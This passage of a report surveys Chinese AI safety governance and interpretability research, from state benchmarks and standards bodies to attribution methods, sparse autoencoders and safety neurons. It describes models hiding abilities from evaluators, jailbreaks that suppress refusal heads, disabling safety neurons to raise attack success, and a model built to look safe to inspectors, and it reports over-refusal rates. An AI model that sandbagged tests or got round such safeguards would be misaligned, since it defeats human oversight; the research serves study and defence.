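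In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that China urgently needs regular, professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone can trigger later. A question bank is unlikely to find one, since the model may behave normally until it receives the trigger.

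Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This would be better than self-assessment alone, but how much better would depend on whether the third party could write its own test questions and choose which version of the model to examine.

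### State-backed tests and the new working group

The best-known third-party evaluator is CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024. The benchmark originally covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safe use in applications. According to the newsletter ChinAI, its topics included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", so CAICT was interested from the start in what a model might do on its own.

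CAICT published results for much less than it planned to test. Its results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, models' tendency to state false or invented things as fact. All fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10 per cent, though the rates varied widely. Later that year it tested coding models, and AI Safety in China reports that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In a report covered in the same edition, CAICT acknowledged the risk of people losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. CAICT also says in the preface to its 2026 governance report that safety testing is getting harder.

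On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for particular industries such as energy and finance. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. According to AI Safety in China, these agents rarely generated harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

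The categories that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would publish results from its tests for deception and loss of control. CAICT has also tended to publish results without naming the models. The public can learn from these results that coding models in general have weak safeguards, but they are of little use to a customer choosing between two products or a foreign government worried about a particular model. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, and a regulator could presumably ask for the names.

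On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group on AI safety. A group on emerging technologies had previously handled AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for evaluating information security. People from a leading AI laboratory and several official testing bodies are therefore in charge of writing the standards.

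Explainability does not appear by name among the six priorities that TC260 published for 2026. These are grading the security of AI applications, assessing the maturity of companies' AI security capabilities, humanlike interactive services, agents, safety guardrails, and data security and personal information. Better tests of agents and guardrails could still produce useful records of what systems do. But a national method of measuring explanations, with the pass mark that the central bank left out, is probably not coming soon.

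Agents have received the most attention, partly because of OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026 and drew warnings from several government bodies. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and uninstalling it safely. TC260's later report on agents proposed eight standards and gave priority to six, which it aims to produce within one or two years. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* predicts that a basic security framework for agents will come first. WG9 may also revise TC260's January 2025 plan of standards for implementing the first AI Safety Governance Framework, because no matching plan for version 2.0 had appeared by the spring of 2026.

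At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's evaluation results. With mutual recognition, a model that had passed a test in one country would not have to repeat it in another. Countries already do this for many products, which saves companies money. For AI, it could also give governments a reason to agree on how to test for dangerous abilities.

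Companies' test results under TC260-003 would be a poor place for governments to start sharing results because, like FlagEval's, they combine dangerous content and political offences in one score. Tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack would be easier to share, because two governments could agree on what counts as success. But a model might hide its abilities from evaluators, a problem TC260 itself raised in September. A model that did this in Shanghai might also do it in London, and if each government accepted the other's results, neither might investigate further.

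## Chinese research on explaining individual outputs, from 2017

A bank that follows the central bank's 2021 standard can use Shapley values as an explanation method. Shapley values are an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Of all the research on explaining AI, work on attribution comes closest to what Li Ming would want to ask, because it deals with one decision at a time. Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has worked on the mathematics of such methods for years. Zhang's earlier work tried to make the network itself easier to interpret.

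### Networks with readable parts

In 2017 Zhang was working on convolutional networks at the University of California, Los Angeles. These networks recognise images by sliding small filters across them, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern appears. In an ordinary network, one filter may respond to both a cat's head and its leg, so it is hard to say what the filter detects.

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) adds a penalty to training that compares each filter's map with a set of templates, most of which have a single peak, each in a different place. The penalty is low if the map has one clear peak for one category of image and little activation for all others. The filter therefore tends to respond to one part of one kind of animal, and nobody has to label the parts in the training images.

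To test this, they measured how often a filter's active region overlapped the same body part. For VGG-16, a widely used image network, the modification raised the average score on six kinds of animal from 0.495 to 0.770. Accuracy rose from 89.7 to 91.6 per cent when the network had to tell the six animals apart, but fell from 98.7 to 95.4 per cent when it had to recognise only one kind, more than tripling the number of errors.

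*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) continued this approach, which has two drawbacks for anyone who needs a decision explained. The company has to train its model this way in advance, and knowing that a filter detects heads doesn't tell you how much the head mattered to a particular answer.

### The interaction formula

From 2021 the group concentrated on already trained networks, hiding parts of an input and recording how the output changed. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, give the example of the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and hiding any one of them removes that meaning. A method that only scored individual words would miss their combined meaning.

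They measure the joint effect with a formula from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend:

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

S is the set of words whose joint effect we want, and I(S) is that effect. T stands for each subset of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in S and T, and v(T) is the model's score when given only the words in T. The formula adds v(T) if |S| − |T| is even and subtracts it if |S| − |T| is odd.

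Suppose Li Ming's platform has a model that reads notes about couriers and scores the case for a fine. Let A be the word "cancelled" and B the word "repeatedly". The score is 0 with both words hidden, 1 with only A visible, 0.5 with only B visible, and 3 with both. Then

I(A,B) = v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5.

"Cancelled" contributes 1 by itself, "repeatedly" contributes 0.5, and the combination adds another 1.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, which gives 1.75 for "cancelled" and 1.25 for "repeatedly". Someone who saw only those two numbers couldn't tell that half the score came from the combination.

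Ren, Li and colleagues proved that the effects always add up to the model's score, whichever words are hidden, and they regard this as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. But this would be true for any function v, even a table of random numbers, because the formula for I(S) only rewrites one list of numbers as another of the same length. The exact match is therefore no evidence that a network uses simple patterns. Their more interesting claim is that nearly all the effects are close to zero, so a short list of patterns is enough. They found that 10 to 100 were usually sufficient.

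### When a short list is enough

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that interactions are sparse (few of them matter) under three conditions:

- Interactions among more than a certain number of words have no effect.
- On average, the model's score rises as more words become visible.
- The score does not collapse when words are hidden. If m′ of m words remain visible, the average score must be at least (m′/m)^p times what it was, for some positive constant p. With p = 1, hiding half the words may cost at most half the score.

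Under these conditions, the number of important interactions of each size grows roughly as a power of the number of words n, while the number of possible interactions doubles with every added word. The exponent depends mainly on p, which was about 0.9 to 1.5 in the tests. The limit is much weaker if positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, choosing ten words from each sentence, which gives 1,024 possible subsets. On average, only about 29, 51 and 30 interactions mattered in the three models, below the theoretical limits of about 198, 293 and 184. Between 84 and 90 per cent of the sentences met the second condition. The other sentences also had fairly few important interactions, but the proof does not cover them.

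The proof also fails for some tasks. Ren, Gao and colleagues mention the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Any digit can reverse the answer, so seeing a few more digits brings the model no closer to it. Such cases seem unusual when classifying sentences or images, but I am less confident about arithmetic or computer code, where one symbol often changes the result.

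Later versions of the method add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of their words is visible. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) argues that the earlier proof of sparsity extends to these, because an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "hidden" and "visible" swapped. But *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) acknowledges that sparsity was still unproven for methods that use both kinds together.

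Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, derive a limit for the combined version. The limit depends on how far the effects cancel, which they measured in real models rather than derived. Across image, language and 3D-shape models, they found an average of 10 to 79 important interactions per input, out of one or two thousand. The 100 strongest reproduced the models' scores with an R² of 0.997, compared with 0.6 for the surrogate tree in Li Ming's loan example. The match is very close, but it covers only the model's scores on masked versions of one input, so a bank can't use it to predict how the model will treat the next applicant.

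### Why a model answered "assault"

The group's application most relevant to the law is *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which Zhang wrote with researchers from several Chinese institutions. They examined two general language models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1, and two specialised in law, the English SaulLM and the Chinese BAI-Law. They took the cases from five legal datasets, using 100 for each task.

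Two senior lawyers chose ten phrases from each case. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant to the charge, irrelevant, or forbidden. Most forbidden phrases described someone else's actions. An AND interaction counted as reliable if it included at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For OR interactions, the researchers divided the effect equally among the phrases and counted the relevant phrases' share as reliable.

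Over half of the interaction effects were unreliable, even though the researchers only analysed cases that the models had judged correctly. In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and slightly injured him, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly gave "assault" as Andy's offence. But the phrase "with a shovel", which concerns only Bob, added 0.93 to the score for that answer, about twice as much as "slightly injured" did. Only 41.5 per cent of SaulLM's effects in this case were reliable, compared with 44.5 per cent of BAI-Law's.

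This is good evidence that a model can give a correct answer for bad reasons. The exact share of unreliable effects is less informative, because the researchers added irrelevant emotional words or occupations to some cases to see whether the models would use them, and because the labels are strict. In Andy's case, "had an argument" counts as irrelevant, although three of the sixteen annotators disagreed and a court might well want to know about a quarrel.

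The researchers also found that the models relied mostly on small groups of phrases, which they take as a challenge to the idea that language models can reason in long chains. I don't think the experiment supports that conclusion, because the prompt asked for the charge in one word, so the models couldn't reason in writing first, the way many current models do.

Another case shows a weakness in the reliability score itself. Two men rob a judge at knifepoint, and SaulLM answers "robbery". When the researchers changed the victim to a volunteer or a programmer, the answer became "not mentioned", although the victim's job does not affect whether a robbery took place. Yet the share of reliable effects stayed above 80 per cent, about twice the share in Andy's case. The researchers found this error, the most serious one, by changing one word and reading the new answer, which requires no theory of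 interactions.

### The cost and the choice of phrases

With n words or phrases there are 2ⁿ subsets, so each extra one doubles the computation. In the legal study, the computation for ten phrases and a model with 14 billion parameters took 4 to 15 minutes per case on one specialised chip. Twenty phrases would take 1,024 times as long, or roughly 3 to 11 days.

The group usually chooses about ten words or phrases to test and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) does the same, because testing every combination in a real prompt is not feasible. However, whoever picks the phrases decides what the explanation can reveal. If a bank left an applicant's home province off the list, the analysis could not show that the province had counted against them.

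*HarsanyiNet* (2023) proposes another approach, a network designed to produce exact Shapley values in a single run. A company would have to build its system around such a network to benefit, so the method would not help it explain a decision its existing model had already made.

### What it means to hide a word

A player can leave a game, but a network always needs some input, so researchers replace a hidden word with a stand-in called a baseline. The result depends on which baseline they choose.

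Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Their example is a model that computes w(p − 2)(q − 3), where w is a fixed weight. For the input p = 3 and q = 4, the output is w. If the baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, the output comes from a single interaction between them, and each has a Shapley value of 0.5w. If both baselines are 1, the same output is the sum of four effects of 2w, −4w, −3w and 6w, and the Shapley values are −w for p and 0 for q. If w were positive and p and q were facts about a loan applicant, a lender using the first baselines would tell the applicant that both facts helped equally, while a lender using the second would say that p hurt and q made no difference.

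Most of the effects in the second analysis cancel each other, although the model contains only one simple pattern. The legal study's finding that more than 60 per cent of the effects cancelled out in nearly every test therefore calls for caution. The researchers attribute the cancellation to ambiguity in the models' judgments, but some of it could come from the masking.

The group responds by having a computer search for the baselines that give the simplest explanation. Ren, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the original effects survived masking, plus any new effects masking created. On a set of small photographs, their method scored 0.12, compared with 0.40 to 0.80 for four common alternatives (lower is better). They acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computing.

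This is an improvement, but the simplest explanation isn't necessarily the true one. The sparsity is also less surprising when the procedure looks for baselines that produce it. Ren, Li and colleagues accept that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as the network, and they call the best choice of baseline an open problem. They point out that the effects add up exactly whatever the baseline is. But the effects also add up exactly in both analyses of the loan applicant, so this doesn't show which baseline is right.

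Small fluctuations in a model's output cause a similar difficulty because they can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially those involving many words, according to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026). The remedy is to estimate and remove the noise first, which adds another choice for the analyst.

### From a score to a reason

Fifty interactions out of 1,024 is mathematically sparse, but few rejected applicants would read a list of fifty combinations of phrases from their own file. The combinations also may not mean anything to a human. Li and Zhang (2023) raised this doubt about the group's own work in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* and proposed four tests that an interaction should pass before being called a concept. Encouragingly, important interactions often recur across inputs of the same kind.

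Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that the phrases a model has learned may differ from human intuition, and that their explanation is "not fully equivalent" to the function the network computes. The legal study suggests a more practical approach, in which experts judge whether the model's reasons are acceptable. A regulator could do that for a sample of a bank's decisions, but it would be far too expensive to do for every applicant.

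### Would this satisfy the duty to explain?

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law does not specify what an explanation must contain. Attribution scores would provide a list of the main factors in an individual decision, which may be enough. But if the person must be able to understand and contest the result, someone has to explain the scores in words.

Suppose Li Ming's platform fines anyone whose note scores above 2. His scores 3, but with "repeatedly" hidden it scores 1. The platform could tell him that it fined him because its records show repeated cancellations, and that it would not have fined him otherwise. If he had cancelled only once, he would know what to dispute.

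Producing that sentence takes only two runs of the model and no interaction formula. Replacing "repeatedly" with "once" would be better still, because the model would then read a normal note instead of one with a gap. I think this kind of substitution is usually better for explaining a single decision, while the full analysis is more useful to a company or regulator looking for harmful combinations that nobody thought to test. Li Ming could not run the full analysis himself, because the group's method hides words inside the model, which requires white-box access.

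Neither method can show that a decision was justified. In the Beijing Internet Court's case about a post that a platform mistook for AI writing, an attribution method might have shown which words led the detector to flag the post, but the court would still have needed to know whether those words were good evidence of AI use. In Li Ming's case, no analysis of the model would reveal that the shop was not taking delivery orders, unless someone had put that in the note.

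Public documents do not make clear how much Chinese companies use attribution to explain decisions to the people affected. Banks are the most likely users. CITIC aiBank has declared that it follows the central bank's standard, but this does not establish whether it uses attribution for this purpose. A bank could also calculate a Shapley value for every item in a rejected applicant's file without mentioning any of them in its letter to the applicant.

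## Chinese research on the inner workings of language models, from 2021

Attribution methods like those of Zhang Quanshi's group can show which words in a prompt affected a model's answer, but not what the network did with them. Since 2021, other Chinese groups have used mechanistic interpretability to study this, often on American models with open weights.

### The neurons behind a fact

A language model asked to complete "The capital of Ireland is ___" will probably answer "Dublin". In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), from Peking University and Microsoft Research, looked for the neurons responsible for such answers. They studied BERT, an early and fairly small language model from Google. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons of the relevant kind, or 36,864 in all.

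They scored each neuron by raising its activity from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Here w is the neuron's activity, w̄ is its normal level, α is the fraction of that level reached so far, and P is the probability of "Dublin". The integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the difference in that probability with the neuron on and off. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with one neuron off, that neuron scores 0.15.

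A neuron could also score well because it handles grammar or a particular word in the prompt. To filter out such neurons, the researchers phrased each fact in eight or nine ways on average and kept the neurons that scored well on most phrasings. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

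Then they changed these neurons and compared the results with the same changes to other neurons:

| Change | Effect on knowledge neurons' facts | Same change to comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Set activity to zero | Probability of the right answer falls by 29.03% | Falls by 1.47% |
| Double the activity | Probability rises by 31.17% | Falls by 1.27% |
| Rewrite the neurons' outputs to favour a different answer | New answer comes first in 34.4% of cases | 0% |

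The comparison neurons were highly active ones in the first two tests and random ones in the third.

The 29 per cent is a relative change, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the model might well still answer "Dublin". The result is also less impressive than it looks, because Dai and colleagues picked the neurons using a score that already measures how much the probability falls when a neuron is set to zero. Switching those neurons off was therefore almost certain to lower the probability.

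Their other results are better evidence. In text collected from the web, the neurons were much more active when a passage included both halves of a fact (0.485 on average) than when it included only one (0.019). The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences calling Dublin the capital, but weakly to one calling it an iconic destination.

They also tried to erase whole categories of personal information by setting the outputs of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, the model's perplexity (which is higher when the model gives the correct text a lower probability) slightly more than doubled, while for other kinds of facts it rose by only 1.1 per cent. The method would appeal to a company that has to delete personal data, but higher perplexity does not prove that the data are gone, and a differently worded question might still retrieve them.

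The title of a later paper, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), raises a fair question. The experiments show that a few neurons influence which word the model puts in a blank, but Dai and colleagues left open whether the model uses the same neurons when it reasons with a fact.

### Splitting activity into features

Single neurons are often poor units to study. A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns, and one neuron takes part in many of them. Researchers call this superposition and use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the patterns.

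At each token (a word or part of a word), a layer of the model produces a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f. Its decoder then uses f to rebuild the original list as x̂:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some degree. Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the following loss as small as possible:

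loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ fᵢ

The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖, is the distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty, λ Σ fᵢ, increases with every active feature, and a larger λ makes each increase bigger.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activity exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total strength of 7, or by using only the third at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If that feature's direction stands for one concept, it describes the activity more simply than the two original numbers do.

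Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards by reading the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, did this on a large scale. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the American company Meta. Each of the model's 32 layers has autoencoders at four places, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000 at each place. The researchers kept only the 50 strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing active features.

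He and colleagues tested whether the features were meaningful by having OpenAI's GPT-4o read the 20 passages that most activated each of 768 features and rate how clear the pattern was. About 10 per cent of the features had no discernible pattern, and a manual check of some of these found the same. The rest ranged from clear concepts to loose themes. They note that they looked only at strong activations, so a feature with a neat label might respond to something else when it is weakly active.

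An autoencoder's size affects which features it finds. One of the larger autoencoders had a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller ones was a general feature for historical movements. This is good news to He and colleagues, because the larger autoencoder had learned something new instead of merely combining old features. But it also makes it hard to say which autoencoder's features, if any, match the concepts the model uses. A regulator who asked for a complete list of a model's concepts would get a different list from each autoencoder.

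### What the features leave out

An autoencoder's copy of the activity is never perfect. To measure how much this matters, He and colleagues replaced the original activity with the copy and let the model continue. When they did this at just one place, in a middle layer, with one of the larger autoencoders, the model's average loss in predicting the next token rose by 0.162. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the right token about 15 per cent less probability on (geometric) average.

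In a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the same replacement raised the loss by only 0.090. He and colleagues think that the errors may matter less in chat tasks, so the small increase doesn't necessarily mean that the features fit that version better. On documents eight times longer than those used in training, the reconstruction loss near the end was 12 per cent higher.

Other autoencoders have the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several released sets, including those for Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. One of Google's autoencoders for its Gemma 2 model left about 23 per cent of the variation in the model's activity unexplained.

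The unexplained part could be harmless noise, or it could include something important that doesn't fit into a short list of features. This matters for safety because the autoencoder might have missed activity related to deception. Finding a feature for deception would be useful evidence, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model does not deceive.

### How information moves between words

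Autoencoders describe what a model represents at one token. The model also uses attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers understand a few of these heads well. An induction head, for example, helps a model that has already read "Harry Potter" to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". But most heads have no obvious function, and some have several, such as the heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and also handle acronyms.

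Another OpenMOSS team tried to separate these jobs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer with many more heads, each much simpler. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, while its replacement has about 32,000, with 128 active at each token. Each new head can write in only one direction, which makes its contribution easier to see.

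The researchers looked for the heads involved in a task by removing a head's output and measuring how the model's answer changed. Some of these heads are easy to interpret. Given "36+62=", three of the new heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Three more heads do the same for 62, so the model seems to identify a number by combining several rough clues.

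In an automated test on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, the new heads were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. The heads did better in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

He and colleagues report that most of the new heads were inactive, which wasted a lot of computation. Groups of heads also share the component that determines which parts of the text they draw on, so it may be a mistake to interpret them one by one. Early attempts to find heads that work together across layers failed. Researchers would need to find such heads to trace a full circuit, the chain of parts through which a model produces an answer.

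The replacement layers also left some of the original output unexplained. Their errors resembled those of autoencoders trained on the same layers, tending to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions. Since the two methods are rather different, these similar errors may come from their shared assumption that a model's activity breaks down into a small number of active parts.

### Alibaba's tools for its own models

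In May 2026, researchers at Alibaba, a leading Chinese developer, released similar tools for the company's own Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 14 sets of autoencoders covering every layer of seven models. The researchers wanted to use the autoencoders' features to improve the models as well as to describe them.

The simplest use is steering, in which they add a feature's direction d to the model's activity h while it writes:

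h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In one example, a model answering an English question switched to Chinese. Deng and colleagues found a highly active feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered entirely in English. Across a larger set of such failures, subtracting the Chinese feature made the switching less common, while subtracting the feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

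They also trained models to keep the feature's activation low, so that nobody has to intervene while the model is running. The share of responses with stray Chinese fell from 0.81 to 0.22 per cent in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In a model with 8 billion, it fell from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent, only slightly below the 0.70 per cent that two rival training methods achieved.

Repetition turned out to be harder. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text, and Deng and colleagues found features that become much stronger when they do. Amplifying these features made a model repeat itself and suppressing them reduced repetition, so they help cause it. But the same features are also active when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as restating a question or listing the options in a multiple-choice test. If a chatbot handling Li Ming's appeal got stuck in a loop,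 suppressing the features might end the loop but also prevent the chatbot from repeating his order number correctly.

The team therefore amplified these features to produce bad examples and trained the models to avoid such output, rather than training them to suppress the features. This reduced repetition much more than ordinary training did in all three models tested, with small gains on some general benchmarks and small losses on others.

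Another use, detecting toxic text, is closer to regulation. A simple rule flagged a passage as toxic if any of a few features became active. In English, it scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Features found in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic, so such a detector needs separate testing in each language.

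Deng and colleagues also looked for safety-related features that existing training data never activated, and wrote new examples to activate them. Qwen3-8B scored 77.75 per cent on a combined safety measure when trained on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 ordinary safety examples. It scored 71.75 per cent with 8,000 ordinary examples, and 72 per cent when the added examples were synthetic but not aimed at particular features.

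The combined score rose with the targeted examples because the model wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests (20.5 per cent, down from 34.5 per cent with ordinary examples). However, the model did not become better at resisting misuse. Harmful requests succeeded 24 per cent of the time with the targeted examples, compared with 22 per cent with ordinary ones and 20 per cent with the untargeted synthetic ones.

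Perhaps the most useful idea for regulators is Deng and colleagues' method of counting how many different features the questions in a benchmark activate. If new questions keep activating the same features, the benchmark is probably repetitive. Across 17 general benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with one that takes much more computing because it is based on testing many models. Deng and colleagues did not apply the method to safety tests, but an assessor could try it on the question banks that companies write for TC260's safety tests, since a bank of 2,000 questions is a much weaker test if most of them are variations on the same few.

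The release has some limits for outside researchers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Alibaba trained the autoencoders on proprietary data and covered only the main stream of activity between layers, leaving out the separate outputs of the attention and neuron layers. Six of the seven models are base versions, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Deng and colleagues also discarded unusually large activity values during training but, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out, did not specify the exact cut-off. Without it, outsiders can't fully reproduce the training or measure the error on exactly the same data.

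The terms of use forbid interfering with the models' capabilities except for scientific research, and forbid creating content that violates "socialist core values". Violators lose their authorisation. The wording is broad, so a foreign tester may want legal advice before testing whether suppressing a feature unlocks a dangerous ability.

### Neurons that make a model refuse

The most direct Chinese work on safety is *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2024). They studied which neurons change when a developer trains a model to avoid harmful answers, using three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama 2, Google's Gemma and one from the French company Mistral.

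The researchers made two versions of each model, one trained to follow instructions and another with additional safety training. They ran both on the same text and measured how much each neuron's behaviour differed between the two. They called the 20,000 neurons that differed most "safety neurons". These made up between 2.9 and 5.7 per cent of the total, depending on the model.

To test these neurons, the researchers had the less safe version answer harmful prompts. Before each token, they ran the safer version on the same text and copied the activity of its safety neurons into the less safe version, which then chose the token. A separate model scored each finished answer, with lower scores meaning less harm.

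On one set of prompts, Llama 2's score improved from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly better than the −11.8 of the version with full safety training. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer instead had no effect. When the researchers repeated the training five times with different random seeds, they found largely the same neurons, with an overlap of more than 95 per cent.

Chen and colleagues report that the neurons can recover over 90 per cent of the safety performance, but the figure depends on whether one compares final scores or improvements. For Gemma on the same prompts, the score went from −8.2 to −12.6, compared with −13.6 for the fully trained version. The final scores are close, but the neurons accounted for about 81 per cent of the improvement (4.4 points out of 5.4). Across the three models and four sets of prompts, the share of the improvement ranges from about two-thirds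 to all of it, which is still a large effect for such a small fraction of the neurons.

The same method gives a plausible explanation of why safety training can make a model less helpful. Many of the neurons that matter most for safety also matter for helpfulness, but the two kinds of training produce different activity in them. When the researchers copied activity from a version of Llama 2 trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety, the safety-trained version became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect.

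The researchers also built a detector that uses the activity of the safety neurons at the end of a prompt to predict whether the answer will be harmful, before the model writes anything. It was right 79.4 per cent of the time on average on prompts from other datasets. It could be useful as an additional check, but it was wrong about one time in five, so a company could hardly rely on it alone.

It is much less clear what the neurons do. Chen and colleagues looked at which words the top neurons promote and found conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food, but nothing related to safety. They acknowledge that they identified which neurons affect safety but not how. They also used a form of training that only rescales the neurons' activity, so the results might differ for a commercial model whose developer changed all the weights.

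*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) switched off safety neurons in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, and this raised the average success rate of attacks across several languages by 25.85 per cent. Switching off random neurons made little difference. The model had fewer safety neurons for languages with less training data, and it was less safe in those languages. A model that passes a safety test in Chinese or English could therefore still do badly in a language such as Amharic.

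### Attention heads that carry refusal

Attention heads can compare a suspicious word with the rest of a request, whereas neurons process one token at a time. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduces a score for how much each head contributes to safety, and finds that certain heads matter a great deal. Models adapted from the same base model shared many of these heads.

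*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) treats this concentration as a weakness. It identifies the important heads using a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activity associated with refusing, and then removes them to see how safety suffers. It also finds that successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) often work by bypassing or suppressing these few heads. It proposes spreading the safety mechanism over more heads, so that an attacker has more to disable.

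*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) combines the two lines of research by applying the same refusal direction to neurons. It multiplies a neuron's activity by the direction of its output and measures how far the result points towards refusal. Because neurons process each token separately, the paper argues, they must be transforming and stabilising an existing safety signal. If so, a test that examined only safety neurons could miss a failure that started earlier, when the attention heads failed to detect the harmful words.

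All of this research can also help attackers, because published methods for finding safety neurons or refusal heads make it easier for anyone with a model's weights to switch them off. Chen and colleagues mention the subtler risk that someone might build a malicious model while preserving its safety neurons. An inspector who saw these neurons working normally might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

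### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. Most of the safety results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Alibaba's autoencoders cover models with up to 35 billion parameters, but the safety-data experiment used Qwen3-8B. The most capable models are much larger and also work for hours as agents, while most of these tests involve one short answer.

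The few comparisons between model sizes had mixed results. Alibaba's toxicity features transferred better between languages in the model with 8 billion parameters than in the one with 1.7 billion, but training to prevent stray Chinese, Russian or Korean text worked less well in the larger model. An effect found in a small model may therefore differ in strength in a large one, and may or may not persist.

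Another difficulty is that many current models write long chains of thought before they answer, and may try several approaches. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that analysing a single pass through the network may not be enough for such models. They also list detecting deception and hidden objectives as future work. Such detection would be useful to TC260, which warned in September 2026 that models can behave differently when they detect a test. But Alibaba's experiments on stray languages, repetition and toxic text don't show that the same features would expose a deceptive model.

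### How much research there is, and who supports it

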